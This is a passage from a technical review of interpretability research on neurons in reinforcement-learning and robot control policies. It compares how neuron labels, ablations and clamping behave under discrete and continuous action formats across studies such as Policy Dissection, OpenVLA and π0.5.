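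The exceptions mostly follow the theory. In a task where the agent swings up a pole on a cart and is penalised for large actions, the unrestricted agent used extremes during the swing and settings near zero while balancing. The agent restricted to extremes could also balance the pole, but it kept incurring penalties.

Later work turned this into a method. *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (2022) gives each action dimension its own small set of extreme settings. With two per joint, an arm with seven joints needs 14 outputs instead of one for each of the 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Its agents were highly competitive with leading continuous ones. *Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) starts with a coarse set and refines it during training, because real robots need smooth movements to limit wear. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) aims to add settings only where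 the value estimates indicate they are needed.

Dividing actions more finely also works for robots that learn by imitation. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) divided each action coordinate into 512 settings. On simulated kitchen tasks, the best discrete policy succeeded 53.9 per cent of the time and the best continuous policy 52.7 per cent. Both policies built up their actions over several passes through the output network.

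However, agents vary widely in how often they act at their limits. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, measured the share of action components beyond 0.95 in nine simulated tasks. In a maze with a humanoid robot, it was 0.7 per cent under their own training method and 92.3 per cent under the method they compared it with. Knowing the task is therefore not enough to tell whether an agent acts mostly at its limits. A histogram of the agent's actions shows this in minutes and should accompany any neuron experiment.

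Small pushes become hard to detect again when an action is near its limit. Shamass studied soft actor-critic, a method that passes the network's raw output u through the function a = tanh(u) to keep the action between −1 and 1. A small push on u changes the action by 1 − a² times the size of the push. That factor is 1 at an action of 0, but 0.19 at 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. An experimenter who records only the final action could conclude that a neuron does nothing when it has a large effect on u. Recording u as well avoids this mistake, just as recording the score gap does when the agent chooses from a menu.

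When an agent switches direction can matter more than how hard it pushes. On the cart task, where the optimum is full thrust one way and then the other, Shamass's ordinary agent needed 31.6 steps on average, close to the optimum of 30.3, although only 32 per cent of its actions were at 0.9 or beyond. A modified agent acted at its limits 99 per cent of the time but nearly always failed to reach the target, because it didn't switch at the right time. If a neuron moves the switch by one step, it changes the action by 2 on one step in about 32, an average change of 0.06 per step. A neuron that changes every action by 0.06 has the same average effect. Averages over all states can't distinguish these two cases, so the largest effects and the states where they occur are worth reporting.

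### A scale for both kinds of action

A gap of 0.43 in expected reward and a throttle change of 0.1 have different units. To compare them, each has to be divided by something from the same agent. One candidate is the typical effect of other neurons:

R = effect of patching the labelled neuron / median effect of patching another neuron in its layer.

A neuron's effect is the absolute change in the score gap for discrete actions, or in the raw output for continuous actions. R is a labelled neuron's effect divided by the median neuron's effect. If a labelled neuron in a discrete-action agent changes the gap by 0.40 and the median neuron changes it by 0.10, R is 4. If its counterpart in a continuous-action agent changes the output by 0.12 and the median neuron changes it by 0.03, R is also 4.

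R describes the neuron. A second ratio tests the label:

S = median effect of state changes that make the label false / median effect of equally large changes that leave it true.

For the label "more than 0.23 to the right of the pad", moving the craft from 0.45 to 0.15 makes the label false, and moving it from 0.60 to 0.30 leaves it true. If the first change moves the side throttle by 0.6 and the second by 0.2, S is 3. A value near 1 would suggest that the agent responds to position in general, and that crossing the label's boundary has no additional effect.

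Robot experiments show why such controls are needed. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, switching off event-related features moved the arm's path 5.37 cm further than switching off random ones. But amplifying one feature made the robot lift a milk carton higher than it did without intervention, and amplifying a random feature had about the same effect. Even a large effect doesn't show that the action changed in the predicted way. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) injected activations from one task into a robot policy that was performing another, and the robot carried out the first task's movements. Random activations of equal strength only threw it off course. Studies should therefore report R and S alongside the share of cases in which the action moved in the predicted direction.

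*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses another denominator. It divides the effect of editing a few features by the effect of replacing all the activations at that point in the network. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, this ratio is the mediated effect divided by the total effect, which is about a quarter for Blackjack neuron 28. The ratio also works for throttles, but it can exceed 1 when other neurons have the opposite effect, as with neuron 13.

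Yi and colleagues disturbed a simulated robot slightly and divided the resulting shift in its planned actions by the difference between two samples from the same state, which reflects the policy's own randomness. Two of their discrete policies shifted by similar amounts, 0.23 and 0.30, but the relative shifts were 0.19 and 2.13 because the second policy's actions were much less random. The ratio is undefined for a policy with no randomness. They also compared each policy's response to a change of state with a human demonstrator's. This comparison requires a reference for good behaviour, which for the lander could be the simple landing program included with Gymnasium.

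R and S also have weaknesses. If many neurons share a concept, R may be near 1 for each of them even though the group controls the action. If most neurons in a layer are off, the median effect is zero and R is undefined. Widening a network can raise R by adding neurons that have little effect. S depends on what "equally large" means when one change is in position and another is in angle. For a leg sensor, which is either 0 or 1, no smaller change exists. A change that leaves one label true may also make other labels false. Both ratios are relative, so a value of 4 in two agents doesn't mean that the two neurons matter equally for landing safely. The raw effects have to appear beside the ratios.

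## What is known about neurons in agents with continuous actions?

Jiang and colleagues could have applied any of these measures to a LunarLander agent with continuous actions, but they published no measurements for one. The first version of their paper says that a PPO agent in the continuous LunarLander gave "similar interpretable structures", and that violating a concept changed its behaviour predictably too. That version includes no labels, Jaccard scores or altered states for the agent, and the revision omits the experiment.

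What is known about neurons in continuous-action agents therefore comes from other researchers, who used different methods.

### Decision trees as labels

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, gave neurons logical labels quite similar to those of Jiang and colleagues. They used three tasks. In Pendulum, the agent applies a single torque to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. In HalfCheetah, it controls six joint torques to make a simulated two-legged robot run in two dimensions. In the driving task, a network controls a car's steering and speed from camera images. They trained the Pendulum and HalfCheetah agents with PPO. The driving network learned by imitation from about 200,000 pairs of images and controls, so it isn't a reinforcement-learning agent.

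They fitted a separate decision tree to each neuron in one small layer, which had 4 neurons for Pendulum, 8 for driving and 10 for HalfCheetah. Each tree applies up to three threshold tests to the state and then predicts the neuron's activation, so each path through the tree is a set of conditions joined by AND. For one Pendulum neuron, the tree uses the angle only when the pendulum is turning clockwise faster than 0.44. It then splits the angle, which is 0 when the pendulum is upright, into three ranges at −1.31 and 1.44.

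This avoids two problems with the lander labels. The thresholds fall where the neuron's activation changes, not where the agent's prospects change, and the tree predicts the activation's strength instead of reducing it to on or off. But each route must cover at least a tenth of the recorded steps, so a condition as rare as a lander's touchdown might not get its own route.

Wang and colleagues then measured how cleanly a layer divides these conditions among its neurons. Their most informative measure uses mutual information, which is the amount that knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about whether a route applies. For each route:

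gap = (information from the best neuron − information from the runner-up) / uncertainty about the route

If a route applies in half of all states, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the best neuron supplies 0.8 bits and the runner-up supplies 0.5, the gap is 0.3. Wang and colleagues also discount information that the runner-up carries only because routes overlap. They can't calculate this discount exactly, so they use a bound that favours large gaps, and the published values are, if anything, too high.

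| Network | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.301 | 0.182 | 0.135 |
| GRU (recurrent) | 0.276 | 0.183 | 0.161 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.230 | 0.145 | 0.195 |
| ODE-RNN (continuous-time) | 0.306 | 0.188 | 0.159 |
| CfC (continuous-time) | 0.289 | 0.160 | 0.139 |
| Neural circuit policy (sparsely wired) | 0.365 | 0.216 | 0.390 |

The neural circuit policy scored highest in every task. However, two of its designers, Hasani and Rus, also co-wrote the study, and on HalfCheetah its lead of 0.028 is smaller than the spread of 0.042 between its own training runs. The other networks' low scores matter more for single-neuron labels. Jiang and colleagues label neurons in fully connected networks, and in this study such networks have gaps of at most about 0.3, even with ten neurons or fewer. A gap this small means that either a second neuron carries nearly as much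 information about a typical condition as the first, or no neuron carries much.

The method also uses a second classifier to predict which route applies from a neuron's activation. The score is the share of the predicted route's rules that the true state satisfies. Across the six designs, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.47 on Pendulum and from 0.48 to 0.59 on HalfCheetah. An activation is thus a poor predictor of the agent's situation, partly because different routes can lead to similar activations.

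Wang and colleagues checked their measures by testing whether networks with better scores had shorter labels, which are easier to read but can still be wrong. The rank correlations for the mutual information gap ranged from 0.42 to 0.77, with only six network designs per task.

### Do the trees predict anything?

Two neurons in the HalfCheetah agent look meaningful. Neuron 7's activation rises and falls with the robot's stride, and its tree uses the position of the back thigh and the speed of the front shin to distinguish ground contact from flight. Wang and colleagues identify one branch of neuron 3's tree with touching down too early and another with flipping forward. To test these descriptions, they compared the reward in the steps after each branch was active with the reward after all other steps. The totals in the last column are sums of their figures.

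| Branch of neuron 3 | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early touchdown | 5.405 | 5.414 | 6.048 | 6.730 | 23.6 |
| All other steps | 6.235 | 6.233 | 6.031 | 5.813 | 24.3 |
| Forward flip | 7.145 | 6.431 | 5.392 | 4.998 | 24.0 |
| All other steps | 5.360 | 5.794 | 6.425 | 6.664 | 24.2 |

The reward drops right after an "early touchdown", as expected if the foot acts as a brake. But by the fourth step it is higher than after other steps, and the totals differ by only 3 per cent. For the "forward flip", they differ by about 1 per cent. The branches may be normal phases of the stride, since an ordinary stride would also speed the robot up and slow it down. Every route also covers at least a tenth of the recorded steps, which would be a very high rate of accidents for an agent that runs well. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic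 in Locomotion Policies* (2026) divides HalfCheetah's movement into phases by looking for repeating sequences of states, and *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026) studies several environments. Neither paper starts from a neuron's label, so phases of this kind could provide an independent check on neuron 3.

Wang and colleagues intervened on single neurons only in the driving network. From the trees, they suspected that three of its eight neurons hardly mattered. Neurons 3 and 4 mostly followed the car's speed, which seemed unnecessary for staying in lane, and neuron 7 had no tree because it didn't track any state variable well enough. They then removed each neuron in turn and measured the share of the route the car completed without crashing.

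| Neuron removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share completed | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The prediction was right for all three neurons. Picking three of the eight at random would have had a 1 in 56 chance of giving the same result. This is good evidence that the trees can help identify which neurons matter, at least in this network. It doesn't test the labels of the other five neurons, because a crash after removing neuron 6 would fit almost any label related to steering. As with Blackjack neuron 6, ablation can also do damage unrelated to the label.

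A small study with ten people came closer to testing whether labels predict actions. Participants saw the camera image and the formulas taken from the neurons, then chose between the network's actual steering angle and a random angle in the opposite direction. They were right 65 per cent of the time for the neural circuit policy and 60 per cent for the other networks. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the formulas are useful, since guessing would give 50 per cent. But the participants could also see the road, and a bend alone can suggest which way a car will turn. A comparison group that saw only the image would have shown how much the formulas helped. The study also reduced a continuous action to a choice between left and right, so it doesn't show whether a label predicts how far the wheel turns.

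### Steering an agent through its neurons

Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, label neurons by the movement they seem to control. They run a trained agent for five episodes and record every neuron's activation along with movement variables such as speed and turning rate. They then convert each recording into a spectrogram, which gives the strength of every frequency in short, overlapping stretches of time. For each movement variable, they choose the neuron with the smallest average distance

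D = ‖spectrogram of neuron − spectrogram of movement‖.

A neuron that rises and falls at the same rate as the robot's turning would therefore get the label "turning rate". The spectrogram doesn't contain the timing of the peaks, so Li and colleagues compare the phases of the two signals at the movement's strongest frequency. If p is the average phase difference, the sign of the neuron's effect comes from

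ρ = 1 − |2p| / π.

When the neuron and the movement rise together, the phase difference p is 0 and ρ is 1. When one rises as the other falls, p is π and ρ is −1. A quarter-cycle delay gives a ρ of 0, which predicts no direction. Averaging phase differences can also mislead, because π and −π both mean opposite movement but average to 0.

To steer the agent, the experimenter clamps the neuron at c · ρ, where c sets the strength. Li and colleagues usually choose c by trying several values and watching the result. Clamping is also a useful check because the search always returns a best match, even if no neuron controls the movement. It can distinguish a neuron that changes speed from one that responds to it, which matching frequencies can't do because the two can have the same rhythm.

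In one driving simulator study, the agent outputs steering, acceleration and braking as real numbers. It was trained in light traffic, then tested on 20 new maps with obstacles it had never encountered and three times as many cars. Five licensed drivers helped the agent, either by taking over the steering and throttle or by pressing keys that clamped the neurons for speed and for distance from the side of the road. Each collision adds 1 to the cost.

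| Driver | Reached destination | Collision cost | Steps with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO agent alone | 0.75 | 3.37 | 0 |
| PPO agent, human takes the controls | 0.92 | 0.32 | 30.6 |
| PPO agent, human clamps neurons | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| SAC agent alone | 0.75 | 5.75 | 0 |
| SAC agent, human takes the controls | 0.90 | 0.42 | 26.5 |
| SAC agent, human clamps neurons | 0.95 | 0.80 | 2.9 |
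| Human alone | 0.95 | 0.47 | 405.6 |

SAC is soft actor-critic, the method whose saturated outputs Shamass studied.

### The operator's skill and the label's accuracy

Most of the improvement from 0.75 to 0.95 doesn't require labelled neurons. When people took the controls at difficult moments, success rose to 0.92 for the PPO agent and 0.90 for the SAC agent. The remaining 3 to 5 points amount to at most one map in 20, and clamping only reached the level of a human driving alone. The person saw the obstacle and decided when to brake or change lanes, which the agent had failed to do.

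The neurons' contribution is clearer from how often people gave input, which was on about a tenth as many steps as with ordinary takeover. Part of that reduction comes from the interface, since one key press keeps a neuron clamped for a while, whereas a takeover needs continuous input. But a few key presses wouldn't have been enough if the clamped neurons had moved the car unpredictably.

A control can be useful even when its label is wrong. If the key for "brake" made the car swerve left every time, a person could learn this within minutes and use the key to avoid obstacles. An experimenter who chooses the strength by trial can also notice and correct mistakes along the way. A direct test of the labels would count how often a newly matched neuron moves the named variable in the predicted direction on the first attempt, and compare that with neurons picked at random.

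In another experiment, Li and colleagues used a four-legged robot trained to run forward over rough ground. It senses its own joints and orientation but not its surroundings, so it can't avoid trees. When a person clamped its neurons for speed and turning, the average distance it covered among obstacles rose from 6.55 to 16.94. A robot with a camera, trained among the same obstacles, reached 18.64. The person watched for obstacles, but the robot had to carry out the turns while keeping its balance, though it had never been trained to turn on command.

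Controlling the robots by clamping neurons also took skill. Some participants found the four-legged robot harder to control than the car, which Li and colleagues attribute to the participants not knowing how the ground would affect its posture. Stopping it on a downward slope could tip it over. Stopping it required clamping a neuron for pitch as well as the one for speed, because braking hard could flip the robot forward. Making a two-legged robot do a backflip required clamping three neurons for a hand-picked duration. The effect of clamping a neuron thus depends on the state and on which other neurons the experimenter clamps.

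The best evidence for a label's accuracy comes from a test without a human operator. A walking robot had to face a series of target directions while its ordinary steering input stayed at zero. A simple controller measured the error in the robot's heading and set the activation of its turning neuron to correct it. The robot followed the targets about as precisely as with the ordinary input, but it responded slightly more slowly when the target changed. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses similar feedback to adjust labelled neurons in models that control robots from language instructions.

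The turning neuron must therefore affect turning reliably enough for feedback to work. The test doesn't show that the label predicts how far the robot turns for a given activation, because the controller keeps correcting until the error is small. This robot had learned to follow turning commands during training, so a turning neuron is less surprising here than in the agents that had only learned to move forward.

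### Removing groups of neurons

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, removed neurons without labelling them first. They used the continuous-control method of Lillicrap and colleagues to train an agent on three tasks: moving a cart to swing up a pole and balance it, swinging up a pendulum without a cart, and moving a cart to keep an initially upright pole balanced. The policy network has 400 neurons in its first hidden layer and 300 in its second. Meyes and colleagues set between 5 and 90 per cent of one layer to zero at a time, sliding the group along the layer in steps of ten neurons.

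| Task | Removing first-layer neurons | Removing second-layer neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pole on a cart | slow, steady loss of return | sharp loss even for small groups |
| Swing up a pendulum | slow, steady loss of return | little loss up to a third of the layer |
| Balance a pole on a cart | generally no loss up to half the layer | sharp loss even for small groups |

They suggest, based on this pattern, that the first layer represents how to swing something up and the second how to control the cart. The table fits this interpretation, but three tasks with one agent each can't rule out others. They acknowledge that the results may not hold for other networks and tasks.

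Removing half of a layer can leave the return unchanged, so an unchanged return after removing one neuron would be weak evidence against that neuron's label. Meyes and colleagues don't report how much the individual actions changed.

Some ablations raised the return. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the removed neurons had been competing with others. If so, a neuron could have a clear label and affect the action while making the agent worse at its task. The gains could also be due to chance. Meyes and colleagues describe recording one episode for each group, so if the starting positions varied, a few groups would beat the baseline by luck. Repeating the best ablations from many starting positions would show whether the gains were real.

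They also correlated each first-layer neuron's activation with the agent's action. In the two tasks with a cart, the agent did best when most of these correlations were weak, but in the pendulum task it did best when they were strong, so a neuron's correlation with the action is not a general guide to its importance. The comparison is also confounded, because an agent that has lost neurons and dropped the pole encounters different states from a successful one, which alone changes the correlations.

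Single neurons in the swing-up agent were only weakly related to its action. But while the agent balanced the pole, the activations of the first layer as a whole jumped between two distinct patterns, one for each direction of the cart. An agent with a continuous action can thus have something like a two-way switch inside it, involving many neurons. This resembles the agents of Seyde and colleagues that mostly act near their limits.

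An earlier experiment from the same research group, *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018), directly measured how removing neurons changed a robot's actions. They trained the robot to guide a metal loop along a bent wire without touching it, then divided the network's second-to-last layer into ten groups of neurons and removed one group at a time. Each removal shifted the robot's movement in a consistent direction, regardless of which image of the wire the network received, but the shift was large for only a few groups.

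This consistency is partly built into such networks, because after a rectifier, a neuron's contribution to a motor command always has the same sign as its output weight. A group with weights of both signs could still have pushed in different directions on different pictures, but it didn't. For a single neuron in the last hidden layer of a throttle agent, the weight already gives the direction of the push, so a label is useful there if it predicts when the neuron pushes and how hard. Most of Li and colleagues' driving networks use the tanh function instead of a rectifier, so one neuron can push either way and a single key can stand for moves to the left or right. Their version with rectifiers reached 0.88 success with human help.

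Lillian and colleagues retrained the robot from scratch five times and sorted the resulting 50 groups into six clusters by their effect on movement. Every cluster contained groups from at least four of the five networks. Lillian and colleagues conclude that similar functions develop each time, but the clustering is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If the groups had fallen at random into six equally likely clusters, any one cluster would have contained groups from at least four networks about 81 per cent of the time. Some similarity is also expected because any network that controls this robot needs some neurons that push left and others that push right.

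### Match, influence and prediction

These studies test different claims about neurons. None of them tests all three of the relevant claims in the same continuous-action agent trained by reward: that a label matches a neuron's activity, that the neuron influences behaviour, and that the label predicts behaviour.

| Study | Match | Influence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | decision tree for each neuron | removal of single neurons, in the driving network only | which neurons matter; whether the car steers left or right |
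| Li and colleagues | shared rhythm of neuron and movement | clamping of chosen neurons | direction of the movement, with the strength usually set by trial |
| Meyes and colleagues | correlation with the action, without labels | removal of groups | none |
| Lillian and colleagues | none | removal of groups | none |

Li and colleagues come closest, since they label a single neuron and then show that changing it moves the agent. But their labels, such as "turning rate", describe a movement that a neuron influences, while those of Jiang and colleagues, such as "right of the pad", describe a condition that activates a neuron. A neuron could have an accurate label of one kind and a poor one of the other. For example, a neuron labelled "turning rate" might be active in so many situations that no short formula describes them.

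The two methods have also been tested on different action formats. Li and colleagues tested Policy Dissection only on continuous control and name discrete control as future work, while every violation that Jiang and colleagues report involves a discrete action. No published results compare the two methods on the same agent, or either method across the two formats. A success rate of 0.95 can't be compared directly with four changed actions out of four, because Li and colleagues clamp a neuron and let the state develop, whereas Jiang and colleagues change the state and let the neuron respond. A difference in results could therefore come from the intervention or the kind of label as easily as from the action format.

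## Do labels keep their meaning when the action format changes?

An agent with throttles may need to distinguish situations that an agent with on/off engines can safely treat the same way. A label that predicts one agent's behaviour can therefore fail to predict the other's, even if both land equally well.

### What an agent has to tell apart

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) studies agents that see the state only as a list of yes-or-no concepts. Such an agent has to treat two states alike if every concept has the same answer in both. Raman and colleagues therefore call a concept decision-relevant if, without it, the agent couldn't tell apart states that need different actions.

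They measure how much two states differ by their Q-distance,

D(s, s′) = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|,

where the maximum runs over all the actions a that the agent can take. The abstraction error ε of a set of concepts is the largest Q-distance between any two states that the set fails to separate. An agent that makes the best use of those concepts loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ)² in value compared with an optimal agent. This is a loose guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and an ε of only 0.01, it allows a loss of 200 points, which is the whole score at which a lander episode counts as solved.

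Decision-Relevant Selection picks a fixed number of concepts from a larger collection. It samples states from a trained agent's play, computes the Q-distance for each pair, and searches for the concepts that minimize the total Q-distance between merged states. It can also require the concepts to separate a given share of the pairs in which the agent acts differently.

In one example, an agent on a ring of four numbered positions can step left, step right or stay, and it earns 1 for every step it spends on an odd position. It needs only the concept "even", because it should stay on odd positions and move off even ones. With γ = 0.9, this earns 9.5 on average. An agent that knows only whether it is on position 3 earns 9.1, because it has to treat position 1 like positions 2 and 4.

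Without the "stay" action, every move leads from odd to even or back, so left and right are equally good everywhere, and whether a position is even no longer matters for any decision. It still matters for value, since an odd position is now worth 5.26 and an even one 4.74. A neuron labelled "even" could therefore match its label perfectly in both agents but help to predict the actions of only one.

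### A switch and a throttle

The same thing can happen to a lander. Suppose the craft should be falling at a speed of 1 after the next step, and the agent's penalty is the square of its error in speed. In one version, the engine either reduces the speed by 4 or stays off. In the other, a throttle can reduce it by any amount from 0 to 4.

| Speed before the step | Best action with the switch | Best throttle setting |
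|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 0 |
| 2.9 | off | 1.9 |
| 3.1 | fire | 2.1 |
| 5 | fire | 4 |

The switch agent needs only the concept "falling faster than 3". For the throttle agent, the concept still separates low settings from high ones, but the best setting rises no faster at 3 than elsewhere. Going from 2.9 to 3.1 raises it by 0.2, as does going from 4.0 to 4.2. A violation test that crosses the boundary would flip the switch agent's action. For the throttle agent, the ratio S, which compares the effects of changes that make a label false with those of equally large changes that leave it true, would be about 1.

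Q-distance misses this difference. It is 7 between speeds 4 and 5 in both versions, because the two speeds differ most in value when the engine stays off, which is a bad choice at either speed. The simpler condition, that states with different best actions must differ in some concept, captures the difference. The agent with the switch should fire the engine at both speeds, so it can give them the same concepts, but the agent with the throttle needs settings of 3 and 4, so it must distinguish them.

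How much meaning a label loses therefore depends on how the agent uses its throttle. Seyde and colleagues found that many agents with continuous actions act mostly at their limits, and such an agent needs nearly the same boundaries as one with an on/off switch. The theory describes what an agent must distinguish but doesn't identify which neurons do so. It also requires a Q-value for every action, which a standard PPO agent doesn't learn.

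### Why comparing DQN with PPO doesn't isolate the format

Full figures for the PPO agent in the first version of Jiang and colleagues' paper wouldn't settle whether labels keep their meaning when the action format changes, because that agent also differs from their DQN agents in other ways.

The networks are trained differently. A DQN's last hidden layer has to encode how good the situation is, but a separate PPO policy network doesn't have to, because the value network does. A label such as "safely on the ground" could disappear from the policy network for this reason alone. The networks also have different outputs, since the DQN produces a score for each action and the policy network produces control settings.

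The agents also visit different states, which can change a label's score. Suppose a neuron is on when both legs are down, and its label is "left leg down". If one agent always lands on both legs at once, the label scores 1. If another agent produces 200 states with both legs down and 100 with only the left leg down, the same label scores 0.67 for the same neuron. Training PPO agents in both formats would remove the difference in method, and scoring their labels on a shared set of states would remove the difference in states.

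Robot experiments show that an unmatched comparison can be very misleading. Yi and colleagues attached four kinds of output network to the same backbone design and trained them on the same demonstrations. The table gives success rates on their simulated kitchen tasks.

| Output | One pass | Several passes |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 27.1% | 53.9% |
| Continuous | 38.8% | 52.7% |

When both policies get several passes, the gap between discrete and continuous actions is about 1 point. Comparing a one-pass discrete policy with a several-pass continuous one gives a gap of 26 points in the other direction, which readers could mistake for an effect of the action format.

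Even this design changes the training objective along with the format. A one-pass continuous policy learns the average of the demonstrated actions. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average leads straight into it, whereas a discrete policy can pick a side. Yi and colleagues measured success and accuracy but did not examine neurons, so their experiment shows how to vary the format but doesn't test whether labels keep their meaning.

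### The same images through two formats

The closest comparison of activations comes from vision-language-action models. These robot policies turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and developers build them from models already trained on images and text. OpenVLA outputs each action as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs continuous values instead.

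*Not All Features Are Created Equal* compares the average activations in each layer of both models when they are given the same images. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction.

| Layers | Similarity between the two models |
|---|---|
| 1 to 15 | above 0.999 |
| 16 to 28 | falls from 0.997 to 0.980 |
| 31 (last) | 0.917 to 0.938 |

Versions of OpenVLA-OFT trained on different sets of tasks were more alike in the last layer, with similarity scores of 0.973 to 0.992. The new output seems to have changed the late layers more than the choice of tasks did, so labels in early layers would have the best chance of keeping their meaning.

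But similar averages don't guarantee similar neurons. If an offset common to all images makes up 95 per cent of every activation vector's length, two vectors with unrelated remainders still have a similarity of 0.90. Averaging over images hides such differences further. Besides its action format, OpenVLA-OFT also differs from the original in its training objective and in producing eight actions at once.

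When the researchers replaced a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the token model failed every task unless the layer was the last one. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 80.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 95.4 per cent without the replacement. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* attributes the failures to small errors that push a token into the wrong setting and then affect the tokens after it. But neighbouring settings differ by only 1/256 of the range, so the errors must have been larger than that or have grown quickly. Whatever the cause, an intervention can fail in one format for reasons unrelated to the label being tested.

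Models with the same action format can also differ widely. Among five models that all output real numbers, removing a single feature had no effect on success in 28 per cent of tests on SmolVLA and 92 per cent on OpenVLA-OFT. Because models vary this much within one format, comparing one model from each format can't establish what effect the format has.

### Names that hold on new episodes

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* provides the best evidence on labels themselves, because it applies the same naming rule to policies with discrete and continuous actions. OpenVLA outputs discrete tokens. In π0.5 and LingBot-VLA, a second network called the action expert outputs real numbers.

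The rule starts from a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A sparse-autoencoder feature can take a concept as its name if three conditions hold:

- the concept is true in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the feature fires;
- the feature fires in at least 5 per cent of the cases where the concept is true;
- the feature has fired at least 50 times.

The rule tests four activation thresholds, from anything above zero to 30 per cent of the feature's maximum, and keeps the qualifying name with the highest recall. The name must then meet the same conditions on episodes not used to choose it. For OpenVLA, these episodes include new starting positions and a task the procedure had never used.

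This is the separate test that the lander labels lack, but it allows many missed cases. A feature that barely meets the first two conditions would have a Jaccard score of about 0.05, far below that of the weakest published Blackjack label, so the two sets of labels aren't comparable in quality.

Depending on the set of tasks, 15 to 31 OpenVLA features for upcoming movements and 13 to 28 for the robot's situation kept their labels at new starting positions. No individual neuron had a label that still applied at those positions. The best feature outperformed the best neuron in 29 of 30 comparisons, typically with about three times the precision.

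That counts only against single-concept labels for individual OpenVLA neurons. A neuron that mixes two concepts fails the rule even if a formula with OR would describe it perfectly, and the study didn't search for such formulas.

Single units did better in the action experts. The next table covers LingBot-VLA on two tasks, lifting a pot and pressing a bell, with 74 possible concepts in each. A raw coordinate is one number in the activations that pass from layer to layer, and it can track a concept by rising or falling.

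| Units | Pot: movements named | Pot: states named | Bell: movements named | Bell: states named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, two separate fits | 28 and 29 | 9 and 10 | 11 and 19 | 5 and 4 |
| Coordinates, rising | 25 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Coordinates, falling | 18 | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Random directions | 10 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

Single coordinates predicted almost as many upcoming movements as features did for the pot, but did no better than random directions for the bell. Many directions in an action expert correlate with the upcoming movement, so finding a unit that does is weak evidence that the network uses it.

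Results from π0.5 suggest that the difference from OpenVLA may come from how close the activations are to the finished action, which varies between parts of the same policy, rather than from the action format. On a physical robot, no raw coordinates in π0.5's image-and-language part received concept labels for the robot's situation or its next action, as in OpenVLA, but a few in its action expert did.

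### Clamping with the name and against it

A label that holds on new episodes shows only that it matches the feature's activity. To test whether the features also affect behaviour, the study clamped them at 1.5 times their maximum while the simulated robot ran, and measured the share of steps in which the robot moved in a given direction.

| Policy and feature | Direction measured | No clamp | Clamped | Controls |
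|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 12 of 14 tests | as named | 0.00–0.25 | 0.92–1.00 | at most 0.08 above no clamp |
| OpenVLA, "down" in two sets of tasks | as named | 0.34 and 0.35 | 0.68 and 0.54 | 0.20–0.40 |
| π0.5, named "+x" | +x | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| π0.5, weakly linked to "−x" | +x | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The OpenVLA result is strong, with twelve of the 14 tests succeeding. In eleven of those, the clamp moved the arm 5 to 22 cm within 20 steps, and the twelfth was a rotation. The tests cover seven directions, some repeated across sets of tasks. Features with the same name can evidently have different effects, since clamping a single "−x" feature raised the share to 0.99, but pushing along the sum of all the features with that name raised it only to 0.20.

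To find out why clamping "+x" in π0.5 moved the arm the wrong way, the study computed the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activations raises the action most. All nine named features tested pointed slightly against the gradient, as did four linear classifiers trained on labelled examples. The cosines ranged from −0.08 to −0.26, or angles of 95 to 105 degrees, so these directions are closer to perpendicular than to opposite. The tilt is still too consistent to be chance, since random directions in a space of 1,024 activations typically have cosines within about 0.03 of zero.

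The study concludes that the reversal lies in how π0.5 encodes its decisions, because the trained classifiers show it too. More specifically, a feature labelled "+x" may represent the current draft of the action. An action expert starts from random numbers and corrects them over several passes, and at each pass it receives its current draft as an input. Suppose the right setting is 0.5 and the draft before the last pass is 0.45, so the network should add 0.05. A feature that represents "the draft is far along +x" would be labelled "+x", because by then the draft nearly equals the final action. If an experimenter clamps that feature so that the later layers respond as if the draft were 0.8, the network subtracts 0.3. The actual draft is still 0.45, so the robot gets 0.15 instead of 0.5.

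On the physical robot, 57 to 59 per cent of the variation in the action expert's activations at the last pass reflected the action it was generating. The study gives this as one reason why labels there mix the decision with the fed-back draft. The classifiers don't rule out this explanation, since a classifier trained to predict the action would also pick up the draft. Repeating the experiment at the first pass, where the draft is pure noise, would help test whether feedback causes the reversal. If it does, a direction that predicts the decision at that pass should push the arm the way its label predicts.

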